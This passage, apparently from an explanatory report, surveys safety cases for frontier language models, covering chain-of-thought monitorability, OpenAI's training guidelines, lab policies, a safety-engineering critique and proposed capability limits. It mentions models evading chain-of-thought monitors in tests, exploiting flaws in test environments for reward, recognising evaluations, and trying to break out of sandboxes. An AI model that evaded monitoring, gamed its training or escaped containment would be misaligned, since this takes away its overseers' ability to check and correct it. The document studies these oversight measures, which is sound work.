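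The researchers call these proxies imperfect but conclude that as models become more intelligent, they will become harder to monitor through their reasoning. They also describe monitorability as a core pillar of OpenAI's safety cases. If they are right, ordinary progress will weaken this support for the safety cases, even if no developer tries to hide anything.

OpenAI found the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, which fits the prediction. Mowshowitz thinks monitors with access to both the reasoning and the actions could still catch particular sabotage attempts for now, but he expects the reasoning to lose most of its value where it matters most. OpenAI is looking into alternatives, including monitors that read activations, which would rely on probes and have the same limits.

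### What developers do

Applying safety cases to large language models is a recent idea. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers of the most capable models should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any of the company's most advanced reinforcement learning runs continues. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI concedes that such cases are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

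The guidelines deal with alignment training (making the model act as people intend), containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes some of the measures:

- Developers should avoid rewarding a model for completing tasks by exploiting flaws in the test environment.
- They should track whether models recognise tests, with thresholds that block further progress.
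- Automated graders should not see the chain of thought, so that training does not teach the model to make its reasoning look good.
- Developers should store records of agents' activity where nobody can alter them.
- A live monitor should be able to pause a training run and alert someone on call.

Several of these guidelines protect evidence as well as prevent harm, which is unusual and sensible. A safety case that relies on reading a model's reasoning needs an argument that training has left the reasoning readable, and the rule about graders would be part of that argument. Mowshowitz doubted that the guidelines would be enough but thought that fully implementing them would put the industry "miles ahead" of where it was. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the deployment of the finished model.

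OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) described how the company manages the risks of its frontier models. It divides a model's life into research, use by employees and public release, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. It uses several layers of protection so that if one fails, the others can limit the damage. During training, when it is least sure of a model's alignment, it relies mainly on monitoring and on sandboxes, which are isolated environments that restrict what the model can reach. It runs frontier training without live internet access and tests the isolation by having its strongest models try to break out. As more people gain access to a model, the company relies more on alignment and on controls on the wider system.

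Combining alignment tests, a monitor and a sandbox resembles the layered protection of a nuclear plant, but nobody has shown that these layers fail independently. A single advance in capability may well increase evaluation awareness and reduce monitorability, which could weaken the alignment tests and the monitor at the same time. The sandbox is least exposed to this problem because it doesn't depend on what the model reveals, but it has to be opened once the model starts doing useful work.

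A few months earlier, in May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework covers loss of control, among other risks. OpenAI still bases its decisions on an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework.

#### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also written safety cases into their policies. A 2025 comparison, *All the lab's AI safety plans*, quotes Anthropic's commitment to develop an "affirmative case" that identifies the most immediate risks from models with misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels. Under this wording the developer must show that a model is safe, whereas under a purely test-based policy a model would pass if nobody had found a problem. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026,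 and it now centres on published roadmaps for safety work and periodic reports on risk.

According to the same comparison, Google DeepMind treats certain test results as alerts. When a model gets such a result, the company draws up a response plan, which internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council review and approve.

In all three companies, the people who judge the argument work for the organisation that wants to release the model, or sit on a body that oversees it. Conventional safety cases also come from the manufacturer, but a regulator usually has the power to reject them.

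### The critique from safety engineering

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) examine these efforts from the perspective of the field that invented safety cases, which the British nuclear industry has used since 1965. They argue that AI researchers have adopted the term but omitted much of the method.

Feakins and colleagues' main complaint is that safety cases for language models start too late. In other industries engineers begin the safety case with the design and maintain it until they retire the system. Under most published proposals for language models, developers would argue that a finished model is safe to deploy because they looked for dangerous behaviour and found none. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".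 For a language model, such decisions could include leaving certain material out of the training data or rejecting an architecture that would obscure the chain of thought.

Feakins and colleagues also criticise how some proposed safety cases are constructed. In one published template, the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is sufficient. Another proposal calls for a separate safety case for the first stage of training, although choices at one stage affect the hazards at the next. A third suggests that arguments about an organisation's safety culture matter only for less capable systems, whereas they would expect the opposite.

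They see a danger of "paper safety", in which a document merely confirms a decision somebody has already made. Some AI researchers share this worry. Greenblatt has argued that safety cases have bad effects on how people think and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a proper safety case is to gather evidence about risk throughout development.

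OpenAI's later guidelines partly address this criticism. They apply during training, and the reviews between stages could stop a model before anyone has a finished product to defend. But the guidelines are for reinforcement learning and leave deployment to another document, so they keep some of the division that Feakins and colleagues criticise.

The comparison with aircraft hides another problem for a full-life safety case, which is that the effects of development decisions are much harder to predict for a language model. An engineer who thickens a wing spar can use well-tested theory to predict how much more load it will bear. Nobody can predict nearly as precisely how filtering the training data will change a model's behaviour, so developers have to train the model and test it. Recording the decision is still worthwhile because it gives an assessor something to question. But a feasible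 amount of testing is persuasive in aviation because there are strong prior reasons to expect no dangerous faults, and a record of development decisions doesn't yet provide such reasons for a language model.

### Limits tied to monitoring

Pachocki proposed in an essay on 22 November 2026 that developers who can't yet make a strong safety case for a more capable model agree not to build it until they can. He expected current methods of auditing alignment to degrade further and models to become more aware of tests, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. He wanted developers to agree on limits that they would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour better, for instance with a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. He also called for attempts to break a safety case before anyone relies on it.

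OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November. It proposed requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each capability threshold. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor what models do.

They would measure capability mainly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. For a text of *N* tokens,

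log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) Σ log *pᵢ*,

where *pᵢ* is the probability that the model gave to the *i*th token before seeing it. Lower is better. On OpenAI's main evaluation set GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-4 gave the correct token a typical probability of about 40%, and a score of 0.70 would mean about 50%. Pachocki expects new capabilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70 but says that OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

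A lower limit on perplexity is relevant to monitoring because Pachocki and colleagues had found that models with lower perplexity reason better without writing anything down. The limit therefore indirectly restricts silent reasoning. The connection is loose, because they also found that architecture and later training matter. A developer could stay above the limit and still produce a model that nobody can monitor. Pachocki accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning.

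The proposal also contains no figures. Do Rosario (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* that Pachocki did not specify the first limit or when it might take effect. Altman and Brockman did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the agreement. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's perplexity scores because the scores come from its internal code. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* contrasts the proposal with a plan that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a few hours earlier. Amodei wants a law under which public agencies or licensed outsiders would test models and could block their training or release. Language model developers would then face an assessor who could refuse their safety case, as aircraft makers have long had to.
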